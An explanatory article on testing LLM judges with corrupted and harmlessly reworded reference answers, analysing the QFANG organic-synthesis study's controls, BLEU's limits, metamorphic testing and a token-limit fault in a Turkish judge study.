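# Testing an LLM judge with corrupted and harmlessly reworded reference answers

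## What is an LLM judge, and what are negative and oracle controls?

An LLM judge is a large language model, together with its prompt and grading criteria, that grades the outputs of other models. Developers use LLM judges when a task has no single right answer that a simple program could check, as with an essay, a summary or laboratory instructions, and when human graders would be too slow or expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the practice. It compared the verdicts of judges such as GPT-4 on chatbot replies with human verdicts.

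A judge makes mistakes like any other model, so its scores need to be checked. One way is to have it score answers whose quality the tester already knows. The tester makes these by altering a reference, which is an answer that counts as correct. A negative control is a reference with a planted error, such as a wrong reagent or two swapped steps, and a sound judge should mark it down. If the tester makes only harmless changes to wording, naming or layout, the result is an oracle control, which should score near the top. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a judge of chemical procedures with both kinds of control in *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, calling them "negative baselines" and the "Oracle baseline".

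### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

The prompt contains at least the task, the answer to grade and some instructions for grading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimal template, which tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and instructs it to rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The template has slots for the question and the response, and it requires the reply to give step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number. A script can extract the number, and a person who doubts it can read the reasoning.

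"Accuracy" and "clarity" can be interpreted in many ways. A rubric makes them more specific by setting out the criteria in writing, along with how many points each is worth. The rubric of Liu and colleagues, for example, divides 100 points among the core reaction, the workup and purification, the conditions, and safety. Other rubrics consist of yes-or-no questions, one per criterion. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an advantage of such lists is that the judge no longer has to calibrate a numeric scale.

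The prompt may also include the reference, which matters most where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten math questions. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 gradings. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced that to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced it to 3. GPT-4 failed even on problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. GPT-4 is a very old model by now, but the experiment shows why a reference is useful. With one, a judge can do part of its work by comparing two texts, without working out the answer itself.

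The judge described so far grades one answer at a time. A pairwise judge receives two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing answers is often easier than scoring them. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored answers with a rubric. An automated grader built on GPT-5.4 also agreed with the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared pairs than when it used the rubric.

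Pairwise comparison has its own drawbacks, though. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists two other known biases of pairwise judges, which are favoring long answers and favoring their own. It argues that assigning points against fixed criteria is a materially different setting for all three biases.

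Negative and oracle controls fit single-answer grading most naturally, because the tester makes a prediction about a score. A pairwise judge that picks the sound procedure over the corrupted one has ranked them correctly, but its verdict doesn't show how many points the judge would deduct for the error. If both procedures are correct and differ only in wording, the judge should declare a tie.

### Why word overlap fails on procedures

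Before LLM judges, researchers usually graded generated text automatically by counting how much of it matched a reference. The best-known metric of this kind is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002). It calculates the share of the text's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. If the text is shorter than the reference, it multiplies this mean by a penalty. The final score is between 0 and 1.

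Liu and colleagues use two substitutions to explain why this does not work for chemistry. Triethylamine is a common base that chemists also write as NEt<sub>3</sub>, so replacing one name with the other does not change the procedure. Sodium hydride (NaH) and sodium hydroxide (NaOH) have similar formulas but are different substances. Hydride is a far stronger base, and a reaction that depends on it will generally fail with hydroxide. Liu and colleagues call substituting hydroxide for hydride a fundamental and potentially dangerous misunderstanding of the conditions the reaction requires.

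BLEU can give a corrupted answer and a harmlessly reworded one the same score. Suppose the reference is the eight-word instruction "Add NaH to the solution and stir overnight", and the graded version has NaOH in place of NaH. Seven of the eight single words still match, along with five of the seven pairs, four of the six triples and three of the five runs of four. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.71. If the reference instead begins "Add triethylamine" and the graded version begins "Add NEt<sub>3</sub>", which is the same compound, every count is the same, and so is the score. In a procedure of several hundred words, neither edit would change the score much.

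Metrics based on edit distance are even worse, because they can penalize a harmless change more than a ruinous one. Turning NaH into NaOH takes one inserted letter, while turning "triethylamine" into "NEt3" takes twelve edits.

Laboratory instructions in general are hard to grade this way. *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski et al., 2023), which studied biology protocols, gives two reasons. First, small details decide whether a protocol works, and overlap metrics can miss them, including the order of actions and the relation between substances. Second, protocols have no standard level of detail, so one scientist may describe a technique in a single line where another takes several paragraphs, and both can be correct. BLEU can miss changes in order because it counts a matching word sequence wherever it occurs. If two whole steps trade places, the only matches that can be lost are those that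 run across the edges of the steps.

Papineni and colleagues, who invented BLEU, did not offer it as a way to judge a single text, and they warned that its scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgments. For example, the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference uses "economy of East Asia". They expected these errors to cancel out over a large collection when all systems get the same treatment. That is reasonable for ranking translation systems, but it doesn't help a chemist who wants to know whether a particular procedure will work.

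### Two ways to fail, and a control for each

A language model could do better, since its training covers both chemical names and chemical behavior, but whether a given judge does so has to be tested. The judge can miss a real error and give a bad answer a good score, or penalize a harmless change and give a good answer a bad score. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on the website of the testing teacher Cem Kaner, calls the same two mistakes in software testing "the miss" and "the false alarm".

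Each control tests for only one of these. A judge that gives everything full marks passes the oracle control, because every reworded reference gets a top score, and only the negative control exposes it. The oracle control is needed to expose a judge that fails everything, since that judge marks down every planted error and so passes the negative control. Both judges give corrupted and reworded answers the same score. BLEU would be a poor judge of the two chemical examples for the same reason. It gives the sodium hydroxide version and the NEt<sub>3</sub> version the same 0.71, so no pass mark can separate them.

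Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, put this in the language of medical screening, for judges that call each answer either correct or incorrect. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and $q_0$ its specificity, the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If a model's true share of correct answers is $\theta$, the share that the judge will report is, on average,

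$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

A judge that accepts everything has $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$, so the term with $\theta$ vanishes and the reported share is 100%, whatever the model's real quality. With $q_1 = 0$ and $q_0 = 1$, the reported share is always zero. The reported share is also unrelated to the model's real quality whenever the two rates add up to 1, as they do for a judge that flips a coin. Less extreme judges still distort the result. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would overrate a model that is right half the time, at 60%, and underrate one that is right 90% of the time, at 84%. An oracle control tests sensitivity and a negative control tests specificity, though only for the kinds of change that the tester chose to make.

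Some judges come close to accepting everything. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved every item would have been right more than 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at rejecting invalid feedback, at 53.5%, and the worst at accepting valid feedback, at 83.8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current judges, but the imbalance is still a good reason to examine the two kinds of failure separately.

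Some judges tend to be too strict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies in which LLM graders scored essays lower than human graders did and took off points for small errors that the humans didn't penalize. A good result on negative controls proves little about such a judge without an oracle control as well.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

In software testing, "oracle" has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with the one in "oracle control". Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behavior from its incorrect behavior, and trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that should report whether a year is a leap year. If a tester runs it on 1900 and it returns "false",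 the test oracle is whatever decides whether "false" is correct.

Mughal and Bilal note that a language model can write a test oracle or act as one by judging an output directly. An LLM judge is therefore a test oracle in the software sense. An oracle control is instead an answer that the tester gives the judge, knowing that it deserves a high score. The name fits machine learning usage, where an "oracle" result often means the score of a system that has access to the right answer, and so marks a practical ceiling. Liu and colleagues use their oracle this way, as the upper line on the chart that compares their models.

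*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026), however, applies the software term "oracle" to the test material, where it means a mechanical check that an altered answer contains the intended alteration.

### How this differs from agreement with human graders

The more common way to validate a judge is to have people grade the same answers and measure how often they agree with it. Zheng and colleagues did this and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Such tests treat the human verdict as the standard and usually use answers that models produced, with whatever mistakes those contain. With controls, the tester knows whether an answer is correct from how they built it. The sodium hydroxide version is wrong because the tester put the hydroxide there. Nobody has to grade it afterwards,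 and if the judge gives it full marks, the tester knows exactly which error it missed. An agreement figure is harder to interpret because it can be high even when one kind of failure is common, as in the student-program data, or when the judge's scores are consistently higher or lower than the human ones. But controls contain only the errors that a tester thought to plant, and a judge that catches all of those may still miss the mistakes that models make on their own.

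## How did the organic-synthesis study test its judge?

Liu and colleagues built their judge at Microsoft Research to grade QFANG, a language model that writes laboratory procedures for organic chemistry. QFANG receives a reaction equation, which shows the starting materials and the product, and has to supply the missing details, such as the solvent, quantities, temperature, order of steps and method for isolating the product. Software that plans syntheses often produces only the equation, which isn't enough for a chemist or a robot to run the reaction.

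The answer is a list of actions. There are 25 types of action, such as "Add", "Wash" and "Change temperature", each with its own inputs. Many actions also name the mixture they produce. For example, the steps might be to dissolve the starting materials to get Mixture 1, put Mixture 1 under nitrogen, heat it to 120 °C, and then add water to get Mixture 2. The rigid syntax is meant to let automated equipment read the procedure.

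The references come from US patents, which describe experiments in ordinary prose. A language model first labeled the chemicals in each description, and then a model translated the description into a short program whose functions are the actions. A final check compared the result with the patent's text. Of about 4.4 million raw entries, 905,990 remained after cleaning and checking. Liu and colleagues set aside the most recent tenth, from patents published between July 2023 and June 2024, as the test set.

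They also describe patent procedures as often noisy, with inconsistent quantities and incomplete workups (the steps that stop a reaction and separate the product). They therefore filtered the training data for quality but describe no such filter for the test set, so some of the references that the judge treats as correct may have the same faults.

### The judge and its rubric

The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort. Its prompt contains the rubric, the procedure to grade, and the reference, which it should treat as the gold standard. The judge returns a score from 0 to 100 and a detailed justification.

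The core reaction, including its stoichiometry (the proportions in which the substances react), is worth 40 points. Workup and purification are worth 30, and the conditions, chiefly the solvents and reagents, are worth 20. The remaining 10 points are for safety and modern practice, and the judge deducts them for toxic or outdated substances. The judge also penalizes departures from the required syntax, but Liu and colleagues do not say by how much.

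Most of this grading can rely on the reference, but safety can't be judged from it alone. A patent procedure that uses benzene as a solvent accurately records what the chemists did but would still deserve a deduction, so a perfect copy of a reference could fairly lose points.

The study also used two other language models as graders. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored the training procedures from 0 to 10 under four headings very close to the judge's, without a separate reference for comparison. The team prioritized procedures that averaged at least 5 and scored at least 3 under every heading. OpenAI's o3 compared the team's action lists with those of an older dataset on about 80,000 reactions. Liu and colleagues report controls only for the GPT-5 judge.

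### The controls and their scores

Liu and colleagues replaced a key reagent with a chemically nonsensical alternative in one set of negative controls and reversed the order of two critical steps in another. A third set had both errors. For the oracle control, they made changes such as writing "MeOH" for methanol.

The table compares the scores of the controls with those of four systems. "SFT" means that QFANG had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. "RL" means that it also had reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for its own attempts. The labels 8B and 32B give the model's size in billions of parameters. "3-shot GPT-5" is GPT-5 prompted with three worked examples, taken from the training reactions most similar to the one in question. The last column gives the word-overlap score BLEU-4, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

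| Graded procedures | Judge's score | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle control | 90.5 | not reported |
| QFANG-8B (RL) | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| QFANG-32B (SFT) | 74.2 | 59.7 |
| QFANG-8B (SFT) | 72.3 | 59.4 |
| 3-shot GPT-5 | 67.8 | 54.4 |
| Negative control, swapped steps | 39.7 | not reported |
| Negative control, wrong reagent | 39.1 | not reported |
| Negative control, both errors | 26.8 | not reported |

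The judge scores the harmless changes far higher than the planted errors. Even swapped steps, which caused the smaller drop, score 50.8 points below the oracle control. The judge therefore isn't giving everything high marks or everything low marks. It also isn't just counting differences between two texts, unless the planted errors changed far more text than the synonyms did.

Each type of single error lowered the score by more than 50 points on average, although no category is worth more than 40. The judge must therefore have deducted points from at least two categories for one planted error, or also applied the syntax penalty. Deducting from two categories makes sense for a wrong reagent. The reagent belongs under the conditions, but a nonsensical one also makes the core reaction fail, and those two categories together are worth 60 points.

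Two errors lower the score more than one, as they should, but by far less than twice as much. Adding a step swap to a procedure that already has a wrong reagent lowers the score by another 12.3 points. The full deductions for each error alone, 51.4 points for the reagent and 50.8 for the swap, could not both apply because they would take the score below zero. Once the judge has found a procedure unworkable, it has few points left to deduct. The scale is therefore compressed near the bottom, where a 12-point difference may reflect a much larger difference in quality than it would near the top.

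These are severe errors. A chemically nonsensical reagent should be easy to spot, and a plausible but wrong one would be harder. Liu and colleagues use the swap of sodium hydride for sodium hydroxide to argue against word overlap. That swap is closer to the harder kind of error, but they report no score for it.

The step swaps may also have been easy to spot without knowing any chemistry. Because the actions refer to numbered mixtures, moving a step can leave it acting on a mixture that does not exist yet. Suppose one step adds a reagent to Mixture 1 to get Mixture 2, and a later step washes Mixture 4 to get Mixture 5. If the two steps are swapped, the procedure washes Mixture 4 before producing it. Renumbering the mixtures after the swap would remove this clue, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether they did so. The low score for swapped steps is therefore weaker evidence of chemical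 judgment than the low score for a wrong reagent.

### Between the controls

Liu and colleagues write that QFANG-8B (RL), which scored 78.2, surpasses the strongest baseline by a substantial margin and closely approaches the oracle score. However, it trails the oracle control by 12.3 points, which is more than its 10.4-point lead over GPT-5, so if that lead is substantial, the gap to the oracle is too.

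It is hard to tell how much either difference matters in a laboratory. Liu and colleagues describe the controls as a clear scale for interpreting the other scores, but no control scored between 39.7 and 90.5, and all four systems in the table fall in that gap. A control procedure with a moderate error, such as a reaction time that is too short or a missing wash, would have given some idea of what a score in the seventies means.

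The averages make this worse, because very different sets of procedures can have the same average. QFANG's 78.2 could mean that nearly all its procedures have small defects. It could also mean that 76% of them are as good as the oracle control, at 90.5, while the other 24% contain an error as bad as a nonsensical reagent, at 39.1. On the same assumption, 56% of GPT-5's procedures would be as good as the control. A chemist would much prefer small defects to a one-in-four chance of a ruined reaction. The averages alone do not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that QFANG's high score shows its procedures are chemically sound and logical.

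The same problem affects the negative controls. Their low averages do not show how often the judge noticed the planted error. Suppose it gave 20 points whenever it caught the wrong reagent and 90.5 whenever it missed it. If $m$ is the share of errors missed, the reported average requires

$$90.5\,m + 20\,(1 - m) = 39.1,$$

so $m$ would be about 27%. If it instead gave every corrupted procedure about 39 points, it noticed something wrong in all of them. A count of the corrupted procedures that scored above some pass mark would settle the matter. It would also give the judge's specificity for this kind of error.

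### Missing information

Liu and colleagues do not report error bars, how many controls they made, or how many model procedures the judge graded. The test set has roughly 90,000 reactions, enough for a large sample, but grading all of them with a reasoning model at high effort would have been expensive.

These omissions matter more for some comparisons than for others. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and that each group contains $n$ procedures. Treating the groups as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

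$$20\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With 25 procedures per group, the standard error is 5.7 points. The gap of about 51 points between the oracle control and a single planted error would be nine standard errors, far too large to be chance. QFANG's lead over GPT-5 would be less than two standard errors. With 400 procedures per group, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points and the lead would be reliable. The difference of 0.6 points between the two single-error controls could easily be chance at either sample size, so the results give no evidence that the judge penalizes a wrong reagent more than a swapped step.

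A reader also cannot repeat the test exactly, because the paper omits the judge's full prompt. The appendix prints the prompts for converting the patents and filtering the training data, but for the judge the paper gives only the summary of the rubric. The prompt's wording could matter a good deal. For example, telling the judge to accept synonyms would make the oracle control much easier to pass, and telling it to require a close match to the reference would make it harder.

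The study also leaves unclear why the oracle control lost 9.5 points, because it reports no score for the unmodified references. Liu and colleagues read 90.5 as near-perfect and as confirmation that the judge tolerates reasonable chemical variation. But the judge may have deducted points for the synonyms or for real faults in the patents, including toxic solvents, for which alone it could deduct up to 10 points. It may also just rarely give full marks. The synonyms would account for none of the loss if the unmodified references also scored 90.5, and for all of it if they scored 100. Even if the synonyms accounted for all of it, the penalty would be less than a fifth of that for a planted error, so the main contrast would remain. The penalty would matter more for comparing models, since 9.5 points is almost the whole of QFANG's lead over GPT-5, and a model should not score lower for writing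 "MeOH" where the patent has "methanol".

*Enhancing Multi-Step Chemical Mechanism Prediction with Graph-Guided Preference Data* (2026), a study of models that predict the sequence of steps by which molecules react, also includes this comparison. On a sample of 110 reactions, its judge, GPT-5.2, graded the unmodified reference pathways and the outputs of two models using five expert-defined criteria. Human experts also assessed the pathways, and in one example they found the model's prediction more reasonable than the reference. Because a reference can be worse than a model's answer, it is useful to score the references too.

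The study did not include a low-end comparison with a well-written procedure for an entirely different reaction, which would show how many points the judge gives for looking like a procedure. A reference with two planted errors scored 26.8, and it may deserve some of those points because it still has most of the right substances, a sensible workup and correct syntax. If the unrelated procedure scored 25, then 26.8 would be about as low as any fluent answer could go, whereas a score of 5 would mean that the judge gives doubly corrupted references considerable credit for the parts that are still right. The study's Nearest Neighbor baseline does copy the procedure for a different reaction, but it picks the most similar reaction in the training set, so the result may be nearly right and cannot serve as the unrelated procedure.

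The controls have no BLEU scores either. Liu and colleagues introduce the judge as a remedy for the failings of word overlap, and scoring the same controls with BLEU would have tested that argument directly. The judge and BLEU-4 rank the four systems in the table in the same order, but they disagree about GPT-5. Its BLEU-4 is higher with one example in the prompt (56.4) than with three, while the judge rated the three-example version as the strongest baseline. We can't tell from that disagreement which measure is right.

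For comparison, *RxnMiner* (2026), which presents a system that extracts reaction data from figures in chemistry papers, describes its judge's prompt and validation procedure and reports valid judgments for all 603 figures in its benchmark. It also warns that the scores do not establish agreement with experts or show that a different judge would give the same results. The same warning applies to the QFANG scores, because they come from a single judge model and Liu and colleagues do not compare them with chemists' grades of the same procedures.

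There seems to be no later version that fills these gaps. Microsoft's record dates the paper by Liu and colleagues to 15 December 2025, classes it as unpublished and names no journal. In July 2026, the paper was still the only one on the project's publication list.

### Syntax and the lead over GPT-5

The controls are made from references that already follow the required syntax, so they follow it too, except where swapping steps may have disrupted the mixture numbers. None of them tests how the judge handles a procedure with correct chemistry in the wrong format.

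QFANG learned the format from a very large number of examples, and its reinforcement learning penalized every malformed action. GPT-5 had to learn the format from the examples in its prompt. If it sometimes wrote an action in the wrong form, it lost points for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Some of QFANG's 10.4-point lead may therefore reflect better formatting. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat correct formatting as part of the goal, since the system should one day drive laboratory equipment. But formatting matters little to a chemist who would carry out the procedure by hand. Scores for each category of the rubric, with the syntax penalty listed separately, would show how much of the lead comes from better chemistry.

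The quality filter may also have helped QFANG. It used another model to select training examples, favoring procedures that did well on the reaction, workup, conditions and safety, which are also the judge's four categories. GPT-5 had no such training for this task, although the similar reactions in its prompt gave it some guidance.

The judging could also have been biased against QFANG, because GPT-5 is both the judge and the strongest baseline, and some judges favor their own outputs. If GPT-5 did so here, it would have raised the baseline's score and made QFANG's lead look smaller than it was. The controls cannot reveal this bias because they are all altered patent procedures.

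### A stricter standard during training

During reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues used a program rather than the GPT-5 judge to score every procedure that QFANG wrote. The program compared each procedure with the reference, action by action. A malformed action received −1, and a correctly formatted action received 0 if its type differed from that of the reference action at the same position. An action of the right type received 1 point, plus up to 1 point for matching the necessary details and up to 1 for matching the optional ones.

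Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this reward counts synonymous actions as wrong, and say they accepted this to keep the checking simple. The choice is understandable because each training step used 1,024 reactions with sixteen attempts at each, which left 16,384 procedures to score before the next step could begin.

Comparing actions by position is much stricter than the judge is supposed to be. Suppose the reference has five actions: make a solution, add a reagent, wait, quench the reaction and extract the product. QFANG writes the same five but adds a nitrogen atmosphere after the first, which is harmless for many reactions. This moves every later action back one place, so the program compares "Change atmosphere" with "Add", "Add" with "Wait", and so on. Only the first action earns credit, and the program penalizes the sixth for going past the end of the reference. A sound judge would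 consider the procedure correct, with one unnecessary precaution.

Two further adjustments keep QFANG from exploiting the reward. The first varies the penalty for surplus actions so that the average reward at each position across a batch is zero, because a fixed penalty could have taught the model to write procedures that are too short or too long. The second discourages QFANG from overusing types of action that earn points easily.

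The oracle control does not show how the judge would treat every kind of change that this reward penalizes. The only example Liu and colleagues give is a different name for the same reagent. The judge might be less tolerant of an equivalent action or an additional harmless one.

Training on the strict reward nonetheless raised QFANG-8B's judge score from 72.3 to 78.2, while its BLEU-4 rose only from 59.4 to 61.3. One explanation is that imitating the references makes procedures better, because most patent procedures work. If so, the reward is crude but still favors better procedures, and the higher judge score reflects a real improvement.

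The less flattering explanation is that the judge also rewards closeness to the reference, which its prompt presents as the gold standard. A judge that recognized chemical synonyms but otherwise marked down every departure from the reference would pass the oracle control and all three negative controls, since each control is a reference with a few alterations. It would also prefer a model trained to imitate references. A procedure that differs from the reference but is just as good, such as one with another suitable base or a safer solvent, would distinguish the two explanations. Liu and colleagues present several procedures in which QFANG departed from its source or adapted to a user's wishes, including one that they believe improved on a flawed patent, but they do not report judge scores for them.

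## How do researchers check that a control is what it claims to be?

A control has a known grade only if the edit had the intended effect. A negative control fails if the edit never took place, or if it replaced something with an alternative that works just as well. The judge then correctly gives the answer a high score, and the tester counts a missed error. An oracle control fails if the rewording changes the content, in which case the judge correctly deducts points and the tester counts a false alarm.

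Bad controls can make a good judge look mediocre. Let $q_1$ again be the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, and suppose that a share $f$ of the negative controls are actually correct. The share of negative controls that the judge rejects will be, on average,

$$(1-f)\,q_0 + f\,(1-q_1).$$

If both probabilities are 0.95 and a fifth of the controls are bad, the result is 77%, so a judge that misses 5% of real errors would seem to miss 23%.

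Liu and colleagues call the reagents they replaced "key" and the steps they swapped "critical", but they do not say how they chose them or whether a chemist checked the results.

### Predicting the effect of a change

The practice of changing an input and predicting what should happen comes from software testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses programs whose answers are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is difficult to confirm that no shorter route exists. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so a tester can run the program both ways. If the distances differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct distance.

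This kind of test can find bugs that a direct check misses. In another example, a program for solving linear equations had a bug in how it chose which row to work on next. It solved one set of three equations correctly, and substituting the solution back into the equations would have confirmed the answer. When Chen and colleagues swapped two of the equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

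Each prediction holds only under certain conditions. For instance, reversing the route is not a valid check in a network with one-way links. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that testers generally need to know the problem well to find predictions that hold.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the idea to language software in a method called CheckList. An invariance test uses an edit that should not change the output. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet addressed to an airline should not change the software's rating of how positive the tweet is. A directional expectation test uses an edit that should move the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the rating more positive. Google's commercial service for rating sentiment failed 20.8% of the tests that changed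 locations and 34.6% of those that added negative phrases.

An oracle control is similar to an invariance test, and a negative control is similar to a directional test. However, a control also has a rough expected score, which depends on the quality of the reference. If a patent procedure omits a necessary purification step, a reworded copy should score the same as the original, but neither should score near the top.

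Predictions about language are also less exact than predictions about numbers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example of the squaring function, which must return the same result for $x$ and $-x$. An instruction such as "replace keywords with unrelated terms" is much easier to get wrong, because someone has to decide which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated.

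*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports about 560,000 tests that applied 36 kinds of edit to the inputs of three older language models. In 18% of the tests, the model's output did not respond to the edit as predicted. The researchers examined 967 of these violations by hand and judged that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the edit itself, which had changed the text too much or too little. For example, an edit meant to add a harmless misspelling to "What is the capital of Chile?" changed "capital" to "apitpul".

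Repeating the tests did not filter out these bad edits. When the researchers ran the failed tests nine more times, 46% of the false alarms due to bad edits recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This is to be expected, because the flaw in a bad edit is present on every run.

### Edits by rule and edits by model

The simplest way to make a control is to use a fixed rule, such as replacing "methanol" with "MeOH" or swapping steps 3 and 4. Rules take little work, and their output is easy to check because a second program can apply the same rule to the reference and confirm that it gets exactly the same text.

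But a rule ignores context unless its author included it. A rule that changes "NaH" to "NaOH" wherever those letters occur would also change NaHCO<sub>3</sub> (sodium bicarbonate), which chemists often use in workups, to the meaningless "NaOHCO<sub>3</sub>". The check would still pass, because the rule was applied as written.

Automatic word substitution has often changed the meaning of text it was supposed to preserve. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, describe a question about whether to leave an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged". A testing tool replaced "charged" with "indicted", which is a synonym only in the legal sense. Another substitution changed a film review's "frustrating patchwork" to "sparkling patchwork" but kept the label "negative". Huang and colleagues found that 44% of the test cases from the leading tools of the time were false alarms.

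A language model can avoid many such mistakes because it reads the whole text. It can also make edits that would be hard to write as a rule, such as rewriting a procedure in another chemist's style or planting a plausible error. However, it may also change something else or fail to plant the error. A program can list the words that differ from the reference, but someone who understands the text has to decide whether the model made the requested change and no others.

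Another model can do some of this checking. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses one to test whether the original and the edited text each follow from the other. Both directions are needed because an edit that shortened "Stir at 0 °C under nitrogen" to "Stir at 0 °C" would pass if the test only checked that the edited text follows from the original. It fails the reverse test because the shorter instruction doesn't imply the use of nitrogen. A separate filter removes unnatural text by comparing how predictable each version is to a language model.

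For an oracle control in chemistry, the checking model would have to identify triethylamine and NEt<sub>3</sub> as the same compound, which is the same kind of ability the control is supposed to test in the judge. The filter is also less useful for negative controls, because it should reject a planted error but would also reject an equally good alternative reagent.

### How a five-token limit created a bias

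Ballı describes a generation fault that shows how badly a model's unchecked answers can mislead. The study tested whether LLM judges are less reliable in Turkish than in English. For each test item, the judge had to choose between an answer that was faithful to a short text and one that was wrong. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark, HaluEval, but for the Turkish pairs Ballı asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write both answers.

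The program limited both the written answers and the judge's replies to five tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Five tokens are enough for a judge that only has to reply "A" or "B", but the limit cut the Turkish answers off after about two words. None of the supposed wrong answers was usable. Of these, 81.0% were the beginning of a conversational phrase such as "Of course", 12.2% were identical to the faithful answer, and 6.8% were other fragments.

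One of the three judges, GLM-5.2, reached a "selection accuracy" of about 64% on these items, compared with 96% in English. Ballı took the 32-point gap for a real weakness in Turkish, and four kinds of evidence seemed to support this:

- The gap had already appeared in a first run with 50 items.
- With 500 items, the 95% confidence interval for the Turkish score was narrow, from 60% to 68%.
- There was a plausible explanation. Reports on earlier GLM models described training data dominated by Chinese and English, so this judge might have little ability in Turkish to spare.
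- In a controlled experiment, GLM's score rose from 61% to 100% when Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek. Ballı then concluded that the cause was an interaction between the judge and the model that wrote the answers.

None of this evidence could expose the fault, because it all concerned the judges' scores rather than the answers being scored. Every run used truncated answers, so repeating the experiment gave the same result, and a larger sample only made the wrong number more precise. The experiment with Gemini changed two things at once. The answers came from a different model, and they were also complete, because they went through a separate part of the program that had no five-token limit.

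Ballı found the fault by reading about twenty of the answers. After Ballı raised the token limit to 300 and told the model to leave out conversational openings, 98.8% of the wrong answers were usable, and GLM's score on DeepSeek's items rose to 100%. The fault had caused the apparent weakness in Turkish.

The fault also distorted a second result, though the underlying effect was real. Ballı showed the judges two copies of the same faithful answer, one plain and one with a bullet point in front. With answers of one or two words, DeepSeek chose the bulleted copy 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish. With answers of at least 16 words, it chose the bulleted copy 81% of the time, reversing its preference. GLM's preference for bullets fell from about 90% to 65%, while Gemini almost never chose them at any length. The judges' preferences had looked much the same in both languages on the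 faulty data only because the answers in both averaged about two words.

The length effect is less certain than the truncation. The long answers came from Gemini and the short Turkish ones from DeepSeek, so they differed in more than length. The two copies also always appeared in the same order, so position bias could explain part of the preference.

### Could a program have caught it?

Ballı argues that rule-based edits have a built-in check that model-written answers lack, and tested this on 50 Turkish sentences that contained numbers. A program was set to replace the first number in each sentence, but Ballı made it skip sentences at random, and it skipped 20. A simple comparison of each sentence with its original correctly showed whether it had been edited in all 50 cases.

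That result is true almost by definition, since a skipped edit leaves two identical sentences. A skipped edit is also easier to detect than the fault that had caused the problem. The same comparison would have caught only the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that were copies. A truncated sentence would pass as edited because it differs from its original. To catch it, researchers need the stricter check that Ballı also describes, in which a program reapplies the rule and looks for an exact match, but they can use this check only when the edit follows a rule.

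A crude automatic check would have been enough to flag the problem in the Turkish study, though a person would still have had to investigate the cause. Ballı had compared the answers' lengths before reading any of them and found that DeepSeek's averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. But this difference became part of the mistaken explanation, on the theory that very short answers are hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish.

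For model-written answers, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 in full for each combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any results. Researchers should also report the average length and the share of answers that are copies or fragments. The sample size comes from a short calculation. If a share $p$ of the answers are faulty, the number a person must read to have probability $C$ of seeing at least one is

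$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

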